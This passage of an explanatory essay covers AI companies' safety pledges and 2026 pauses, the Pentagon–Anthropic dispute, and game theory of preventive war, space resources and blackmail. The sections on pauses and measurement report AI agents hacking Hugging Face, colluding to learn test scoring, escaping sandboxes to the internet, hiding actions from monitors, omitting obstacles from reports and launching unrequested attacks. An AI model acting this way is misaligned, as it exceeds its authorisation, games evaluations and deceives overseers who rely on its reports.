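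This is the clearest case so far of an AI company lowering a promised standard because of competition. Anthropic feared that careful developers would pause and careless ones would overtake them, but it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It lowered the standard because it expected to fall behind, and that expectation is enough to start a race to the bottom.

However, the change affected promises about future models, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever really pause, and they came to prefer an honest statement of its plans to a pledge it would not keep. They also welcomed its new public risk reports, although these still rely mostly on Anthropic's own account.

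The change could still weaken safety at other companies. Eleven have adopted similar policies, many modelled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. If companies also stop believing their rivals' promises, they will have less reason to keep their own.

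In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Within a few months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their work.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

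OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, with stronger safeguards.

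A second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

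Outsiders had a limited view of these repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The two groups found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this.

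In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was not satisfied with how well the model kept to its authorised tasks and reported its actions to users. OpenAI never released that version, but it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

It is unclear whether the delay produced a safer model than the one already on sale. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It may well be better than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI compared it with GPT-6.

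Other companies also paused or delayed work. Anthropic, which had also reported that test versions of its models had got into outside systems, halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had an interest in showing that companies could restrain themselves.

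These decisions show that competition does not always prevent restraint. OpenAI stopped training its best models in the middle of a close race, and then went without a new flagship for almost two months. But the training pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, and in Gan's model even a month's head start improves a company's odds of beating a rival only slightly.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits, lose customers and provoke regulators. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In the models of racing, companies take too little care when most of the harm would fall on others, so a pause that protects the company itself is consistent with those models. A better counterexample would be a company that stopped before anything had gone wrong, to reduce a danger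 that everyone shared. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but there was also a commercial reason for it, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product.

Anthropic seems unwilling to slow AI development for long by itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi analyses the prospectus that the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, and concludes that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. He describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have said that pacing development would make sense, but neither has promised to do it alone.

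### Whether the less careful companies gained ground

Revenue roughly indicates which companies are growing fastest, and it helps pay for the next model's computing power. Most of the figures in this table are from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The third-quarter 2026 figure is from Bloomberg, as cited by thezvi.

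| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |

OpenAI was far larger at the start. Its annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that it was near $70 billion. That figure is uncertain, but it is close to Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $67 billion a year. In less than two years, Anthropic's revenue grew from perhaps a fifteenth of OpenAI's to roughly the same amount.

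The selection argument would predict the opposite if Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and it refused some military uses of its models. But it also dropped its pledge to pause, while OpenAI shelved a flagship model over its behaviour, and there is no accepted measure of which company is more careful overall. Anthropic's revenue grew fastest just after it dropped the pledge, but the new policy is unlikely to explain that growth, because it left the safeguards on existing products in place.

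Product quality is a more likely explanation for changes in sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 45% in the third. thezvi attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. He also cites customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data and claims that demand is seasonally weaker in the third quarter. None of these explanations involves one company taking fewer precautions than the other.

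The lead in capability is also unstable. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place at 53 points on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic had launched it during OpenAI's second pause, which cannot explain the lead because it lasted only 11 days and companies take much longer than that to build a model. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a much lower cost.

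With leads this short, a company that cuts corners has little time to build on its advantage. But saving a little time could also decide which company is ahead at any given moment, so both have a reason to hurry.

Developers of open-weight models give up more control than either company, because anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards. In September, Xiaomi said its best open-weight model scored 46.3 on the same index, ahead of its open-weight competitors. That was about 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. This is only weak evidence that giving up control is not a reliable way to win, because companies also differ in money, chips and talent. A model that scores lower on tests can also gain users quickly if it is free to download.

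Selection also requires the winners to reinvest their gains, and Anthropic plans to do so. By Kahawatungu's count, its prospectus lists roughly $637 billion of computing contracts, and the company raised most of its cash from investors who expect further growth. Some of this money will go to rivals. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, and it has a contract with SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. A company that profits from its competitor's growth may mind losing to it less. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, less enmity makes a race safer, but nobody has tested whether these contracts have that effect.

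### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses of its AI is a rare example of an ethical limit that visibly hurt the company that set it. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States.

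Negotiations broke down in February 2026. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and did so formally on 3 March. The designation lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, which could cost the company far more than losing its own contract.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the courts reached opposite results. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

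The majority accepted that Anthropic could create a risk without intending harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, as the California court had ruled about the other law.

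The two courts also disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic. The appeals court found that the designation resulted from the failed negotiations rather than the company's public statements. On this view, the government excluded a supplier for keeping limits on how customers could use its product, which makes the case more relevant to the argument about growth.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former senior officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

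The dispute has had no obvious effect on Anthropic's total revenue, which more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. Even if the Pentagon had been going to pay the whole $200 million in that quarter, the loss would have been less than 2% of revenue. But sales might have grown faster without the dispute, and contractors may still be deciding whether to keep using Claude. Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the company's risks.

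A supplier that loses a military contract could lose little revenue but a lot of influence. Military use is one way AI could turn into power over others, and the supplier would no longer have a say in that use. The ethical limit would then have little effect if a less restrictive company did the same work. The government was still using Anthropic's ClaudeGov after the designation, and the former officials pointed to the Pentagon's continuing interest in Claude Mythos, which has advanced hacking abilities. A company whose product is hard to replace can demand more than one whose customers have good alternatives.

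The greater effect may be on other companies. The former officials warned that developers would hesitate to set limits if any limit the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises a similar concern about contractors in general, asking whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills could also be a risk. A government can therefore create a race to the bottom among suppliers even if ordinary customers would have rewarded more careful ones. The Pentagon's worry is also serious, because a military that depends on a private company's AI gives that company some control over its operations.

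### Why the record does not settle either question

Only a few companies are in contention, and they differ in so many ways that no one can isolate the effect of caution. A company can grow very fast and still be slowed by its precautions. Anthropic's revenue grew almost twelvefold in 2025. If its precautions had lengthened each doubling by a fifth, as in the earlier example of the two countries, it would have grown more than nineteenfold without them. Nobody would have noticed the difference, because twelvefold growth was already extraordinary.

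The period is also short. Less than a year has passed since Anthropic changed its policy, and the revenue figures cover only two full quarters since its dispute with the Pentagon. Skipping a precaution may increase sales within weeks, but any resulting accident may not happen for years, so early results could make carelessness look more profitable than it is.

Most evidence about how careful companies are comes from the companies themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without the safeguards used in released products, and Astra never did. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that a different test by the UK's AI Security Institute had ranked the models the other way round. With OpenAI's cybersecurity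 filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct because the tests measured different things, but OpenAI's result alone would make the newer model look safer in every way.

The pauses are just as hard to interpret. Competition might have led OpenAI to give its agents too much freedom. If so, the pause repaired some of the damage competition had caused. But complex software also fails in companies with no rivals, so the attack might have happened anyway.

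Bennett and colleagues could isolate the effect of competition in New York because some testing facilities had no customers to lose. Nobody has found a similar comparison group for AI, since every company at the frontier has rivals. The next best evidence would be how much computing power and staff time each company devoted to safety as its rivals drew closer or fell behind, and incident reports from outside evaluators who applied the same standard to every company.

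## Why fast shifts in power reward striking or seizing first

A state that expects a rival to overtake it can start a preventive war, attacking while it is still strong enough to win. Fast growth could make preventive war more tempting, because the state could go from strong to weak more quickly.

War is puzzling even without fast growth, because fighting destroys things both sides want. If two countries agree that one has an 80% chance of winning, they could divide whatever they disagree about in roughly that proportion and avoid the destruction. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why governments that understand this sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have the power and motive to break it.

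A declining state may attack even if it never expects its rival to invade. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. Before the First World War, for example, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise never to push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary. But the promise was not worth making, because a stronger Russia could have broken it and Austria would have had to accept that.

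### A worked case

Suppose two states, one of them declining in power relative to the other, dispute territory that yields benefits worth 1 each year. Both value a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit today, so owning the territory forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war would permanently settle who owns it, but would do damage worth 1 to the declining state.

The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Its rival can offer at most the whole territory this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the rival will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then. If the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to 30% by then, fighting will be worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, or 1.8 in today's terms. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, which is less than 5, so the declining state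 attacks now.

| Chance of winning next year | Value of the best peaceful deal | Value of war now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 5.23 | 5 | Peace |
| 55% | 5.05 | 5 | Peace |
| 45% | 4.15 | 5 | War |
| 30% | 2.80 | 5 | War |

The tipping point is a fall to about 54.4%.

Both states would do better than they would in a war if the declining state kept 55% of the territory forever and its rival kept 45%. They would get 5.5 and 4.5, whereas war would give them 5 and 3, assuming the rival also loses 1 by fighting. But a year later, the declining state would have only a 30% chance of winning, so its rival could demand 80% of the territory and the declining state would do no better by fighting. It knows this in advance, so it attacks now, even though it is neither greedy nor mistaken about its rival.

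Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general rule. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount that both sides together would save by not fighting. In one version of his model, war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and the declining state's chance of winning falls once, by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

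Δ × (1 − d) > d

The more destructive the war, the larger the shift has to be:

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 30% | More than 43 points |
| 50% or more | No fall is large enough |

Powell also describes a reason for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. If a state must pay for a large army every year to deter a rival, it may prefer one war that removes the threat for good. A long and expensive AI race could tempt states to go to war for the same reason.

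History suggests that preventive motives matter but seldom cause wars by themselves. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, however, thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders readier to risk a war but was only part of the reason for it, because in July 1914 they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

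### Why speed matters

If the fall from 60% to 30% took ten years, at three percentage points a year, the declining state would never have a good reason to attack. In the first year, its best peaceful deal would be worth 5.23, compared with 5 for war. If the fall happened ten times faster, in one year, the state would attack at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a speed-up of this size in technological progress, a century's worth in a decade, is more likely than not.

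Negotiating more often would not solve the problem. If the two states renegotiated every six months, the declining state's chance would fall only to 45% before the next meeting, but its rival could hand over only half a year's benefits in that time. The best deal would be worth about 3.8, still well below 5.

Growth can also make a small shift in power dangerous by making the prize larger. If the territory's yearly value will double next year and stay there, fighting now is worth 10.4 to the declining state, which has a 60% chance of winning benefits worth 19 in total and loses 1 by fighting. If its chance of winning later falls only slightly, to 55%, the best peaceful deal is worth 10, so it attacks. The same fall led to peace when the prize was constant. Growth changes the outcome because the rival can give away only this year's value, which is now a smaller part of what they are competing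 for.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, also worries about the speed of change. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he lists AI capabilities that might provoke an attack on the state developing them, such as the ability to cancel out an enemy's nuclear deterrent or to open a massive gap in economic growth rates. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build contacts between their militaries, but Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

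Leaders might also have to decide much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have decided in 20 minutes how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and far riskier course.

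### When striking first improves the odds

A preventive war responds to a shift in power over months or years, while a pre-emptive attack exploits the advantage of moving first in a crisis, which can exist even if neither side is growing stronger. Fearon compares pre-emption to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, however, so without a sheriff neither can trust the other to walk away.

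Suppose a disputed prize is worth 1, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and whoever strikes first has a 65% chance of winning. Each side can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 0.55 to keep the peace. Together they need 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 55%, each side would need just 0.45, and they could agree on a split.

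One of the clearest ways technology could favour aggression is by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first. When that advantage is large, a state that refuses on principle to strike first has only a 35% chance of beating a rival that is willing to.

Fearon found no sign that the advantage of striking first made European leaders in 1914 think war was inevitable, though they apparently believed that advantage was very large. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. But that earlier peace is less reassuring if AI keeps producing new weapons, because a state could face a first-strike advantage that hadn't existed a few months before.

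### Sabotage and deterrence between AI powers

A state that fears a rival's AI might try to slow the rival down without having to win a war, by hacking its computers or by bombing its data centres or cutting off their power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a plan for deterrence on this threat. They call it "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr summarise the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone.

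In the worked case, this would mean preventing the shift in power. If everyone believed the threat of sabotage, no state would try to race ahead, and nobody would have to carry it out.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* lists several weaknesses that its author and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, see in the plan. They say neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Spies would probably not know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat may also fail to deter a state that thinks it can reach superintelligence first.

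Covert sabotage is more plausible than a bombing campaign, but it may do too little to stop a shift in power. A cyberattack that delays one training run by a few weeks would barely affect it. Destroying most of a nuclear power's data centres might stop the shift, but would amount to starting a war with that country.

The threat also gives a leading state reasons to act in ways that alarm others. It can hide its progress, spread its computers over more sites or hurry through the period when it is most vulnerable. Each of these makes it harder for rivals to know how much time they have left.

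*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the worked case, the declining state's chance of winning would then fall less, so it would have less reason to attack. Sabotage would also be less effective. That would help a country survive an attack, but it would be a drawback for anyone relying on mutual sabotage to keep the peace.

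Taiwan creates another danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and whoever gained control of them could become stronger in every later dispute. Powell shows that bargaining over a source of power need not lead to war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but a single concession that causes a large shift is dangerous. In his model, if war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the shift would have to be at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Control of the chips might cause a shift that large if AI came to decide wars, but it probably wouldn't yet.

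### Why an attack may still be unlikely

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop it. The United States and China, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. In support, they cite *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash), a RAND working paper on the variables that make preventive war more or less likely.

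Nuclear weapons discourage preventive war. A rising state that has them can retaliate, so attacking it would do the attacker much more harm. In Powell's model, no shift in power can justify a war that destroys half of what is at stake. The declining state's own weapons will also still protect it after its rival has grown stronger, so it has less reason to fear that growth.

Both protections depend on nuclear weapons surviving whatever AI makes possible. Some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop every warhead. In a 2025 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. He may well be right, but a government could still attack because it wrongly believed its deterrent was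 about to fail. Powell's model also assumes that the worst result of peace is to get nothing, but a government that expected its rival to overthrow it might think peace worse than that.

The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a state might accept a similar risk if it faced a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. An open attack on a nuclear power's data centres seems unlikely while both sides trust their deterrents. Covert sabotage or an uncontrolled escalation over Taiwan is easier to imagine.

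A lead in AI is also harder to measure than a lead in planes or missiles, because tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong. A government may still attack despite this uncertainty, though it might hesitate. Suppose the declining state in the worked case doesn't know whether its rival is about to make a breakthrough, which would cut the state's chance of winning from 60% to 30%. The best peaceful deal is worth 2.8 if the breakthrough happens and 5.5 if it doesn't, so the state attacks if it thinks a breakthrough is more than about 19% likely.

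Secrecy can also make both sides too confident. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, according to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence about Russia's weaknesses, but it couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. A state that found a flaw in its rival's computer systems would have the same problem, because the rival would fix the flaw as soon as it learned of it.

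MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, more hopefully, that abundance could make conquest less attractive. If AI could make everyone far richer, leaders might care more about managing the change well than about getting a slightly bigger share.

A declining state can relax about its smaller share only if it expects to keep it, and a much stronger rival could later take it away. This argument therefore has the same weakness as other promises in the worked case. It is also less convincing for leaders who want power more than wealth, as is the earlier argument that rising incomes make people more careful.

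### Resources that nobody owns

A state can also gain power by taking things that don't yet belong to anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Russia as a precedent. It was a modest regional power in the mid-sixteenth century, but by 1900 its territory had grown fiftyfold, partly because it had better military technology than the peoples in its way. They attribute much of Russia's power today to this inherited land, which it has largely kept through several political upheavals.

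Russia's expansion is better evidence that a country can keep the land it seizes than that seizing land brings dominance. Russia has more land than any other country, but a much smaller economy than the United States. Its territory also grew slowly, doubling about every 62 years on average, so rivals had plenty of time to respond. Much of the land was already inhabited, so Russia is an example of conquest as well as of claiming empty land.

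Far more energy is available in space. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is (R/2D)², where R is Earth's radius (6,371 km) and D is its distance from the Sun (about 150 million km), or about one part in 2.2 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of two-billionths is more than four times too high, and correcting it strengthens their point. A country that captured even a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about two million times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

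Most of this energy would not be useful for some time. Humanity uses about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could double its energy use 44 times before needing everything the Sun produces. At one doubling a year, that would take 44 years. But a country might want to occupy the best places long before it could use them fully, particularly if it expected rivals to do the same.

### How a temporary lead could become permanent

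Earlier arguments about trade and growth left open whether a leader could stay ahead once others had copied its technology. Davidson thinks it could do so by taking resources in space. Technology will probably reach its limits one day, and then the leader will stop improving and others will catch up. But if the leader has taken most of the solar system's resources by then, it will still be more powerful than others with the same technology.

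Suppose two countries have equal resources, but one produces nine times as much because its technology is better. It has 90% of their combined output, but its share will fall to half once the other country has the same technology. If it uses its lead to take 90% of the available sunlight, it will still produce 90% of output after the other country catches up. It could do this without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer than before.

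Davidson is less sure that a country could use space to become dominant in the first place. If a country with 60% of world output could seize only 60% of space resources, doing so would preserve its share but not increase it. Its share would grow only if being first brought an extra advantage.

Self-copying machines might create such an advantage. The table shows what would happen if two countries sent equally large sets of machines into space a year apart, and both sets kept doubling at the same pace until they had used all the available resources.

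| Time for machines in space to double | First country's share |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% |
| 3 months | 94% |
| 1 month | 99.98% |

So whether the race is winner-takes-all depends mainly on how long the head start is compared with the doubling time, and also on whether the first country can keep others out of the space that remains. The table assumes that neither country interferes with the other's machines, which favors the leader. The leader's first launches would have to leave from Earth, where rivals could attack the launch sites. Rivals who foresaw that the leader would end up dominating them would have the same reason to attack as the declining state in the worked case.

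Davidson suggests that the leader might avoid this by credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. But the promise would have to hold after the leader had become vastly more powerful, so other countries would need some reason to think the leader couldn't break it.

### Distant settlements

The same problem could arise on a much larger scale beyond the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. A small probe could begin settling them without people aboard, carrying the information and machinery to start building on arrival.

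By their estimate, accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The standard formula for energy at such speeds gives about 14 seconds if no energy is wasted. That leaves out the much harder tasks of slowing the probes down and building something useful. The probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade, but most of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years.

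MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems are easier to defend than to attack. One reason could be that an attacker must carry its weapons across several light years, while a defender has a whole star's energy and plenty of time to prepare. If they are right, whoever settles a star system first could keep it indefinitely.

A strong defence usually makes peace easier, because neither side gains much by attacking. But it also intensifies the race to settle star systems, because a system that nobody can take back is worth more to whoever arrives first. There might be very little war between settled systems but a reckless rush to reach unsettled ones. Nobody has tested these ideas, and a weapon that could cross interstellar distances undetected might shift the advantage back to attackers.

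### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

International law already limits what countries can claim in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, China and Russia, forbids any country to make outer space, the Moon or another celestial body part of its territory, whether by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military bases from the Moon and other celestial bodies. These rules also apply to private companies, because each government must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space.

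But the treaty lets countries explore and use space and keep ownership of the objects they launch. It doesn't say clearly whether they may own what they mine. A 2015 United States law lets American citizens own resources they extract from asteroids, on the view that taking the material is different from claiming the asteroid.

The Outer Space Treaty has a larger gap on solar power. A country could surround the Sun with its own satellites and use most of the light without claiming any territory. Other countries could still legally use the same region of space, but little sunlight would be left for them to collect. The treaty requires countries to consider one another's interests and to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference, but it has no formula for dividing sunlight.

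Any country can also leave the treaty with one year's notice. At today's pace, a year gives other governments time to negotiate or prepare a response. But if a country's machines in space doubled every month, it could give notice, keep building, and have about 4,000 times as many by the time its withdrawal took effect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that clearer rules could still help, because other countries would be more likely to stop an illegal grab while they still could. The treaty has no court or police force of its own, so stopping one might mean sanctions or an attack on launch sites. Countries would have to act before the leader's industry in space grew beyond their reach, and probably before they could be sure what the leader intended to take.

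## Why threats may favour those with less to lose

An actor can also gain power by threatening a disaster that would hurt everyone, including itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that new technology could make this kind of blackmail much easier, and that it would mostly benefit reckless and callous groups. Targets may believe such a threat from a group that barely cares who dies, whereas a government that values many lives, including those of its own people, cannot make it credibly. Even a small, poor group could then win concessions from a much richer country.

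### How a threat becomes believable

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes blackmail as a game in which the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept the outcome or punish the victim. Punishing the victim usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has a reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg lists four ways to overcome that doubt. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Some threateners, such as Hitler, really are irrational.

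The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about weakness. In his example, a man at the door who threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling (1980) also devotes a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to threats that leave something to chance. A government that would never start a nuclear war on purpose can still risk one by sending warships to confront a rival's fleet. The longer the ships stay, the more likely an accident becomes, and the rival must decide how much of that risk to bear.

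Ellsberg's "critical risk" is the greatest chance of disaster a party will accept rather than concede. Suppose a party that stands firm faces a chance p of disaster and otherwise wins. If W, C and D are the values of winning, conceding and disaster, standing firm is worth (1 − p)W + pD. This is at least as good as conceding when

p ≤ (W − C) / (W − D)

A side's critical risk is the highest chance of disaster it will accept rather than concede. If winning is worth 1 and conceding 0, a callous group that values disaster at −10 will accept a risk of up to 1/11, or about 9%. A government that values the same disaster at −1,000 will accept only 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In a standoff with a 1% chance of disaster each day, the group could plan to hold out for nine days, but the government would give in after about two and a half hours.

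Real crises are more complicated because each side learns about the other as the danger grows. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) analyses the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that develops over time, with brinkmanship on both sides.

Under the formula, a side also gains leverage if it cares more about winning. A government that valued winning at 100 instead of 1 would accept a 9% risk, the same as the callous group, even though it still valued disaster at −1,000. People defending their own freedom might value winning that much. The callous group's advantage is therefore greatest in disputes over things a careful government doesn't consider essential.

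Careful governments that value many lives can also make credible threats to retaliate, as democracies have done with nuclear deterrence for decades. The argument that threats favour those with less to lose works better for extortion, where the threatener must convince others that it would cause a disaster merely because they refused a demand.

A threat works best when the person making it would lose nothing by carrying it out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that digital minds might need a legal right against torture, partly because somebody could use their torture for blackmail. If AI systems could suffer, a callous group could create large numbers of them and threaten to hurt them. The threat would work only on people who cared about digital minds, and the group, which didn't care, would have no reason to hesitate.

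### How targets can resist

A target can refuse all demands as a matter of policy. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion resembles ordinary trade in that both sides do better if the target gives in than if the threatener carries out the threat. But a government that gives in shows other groups that threats work, and they have little reason to threaten one that always refuses.

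A policy of refusing blackmail is hardest to keep when even one refusal could lead to millions of deaths, and a reckless group might test it for that reason. Refusal also protects other potential targets, but the country that refuses takes all the risk. Countries could share that risk by agreeing never to give in and to help one another find the blackmailers, although each would be tempted to make an exception for itself.

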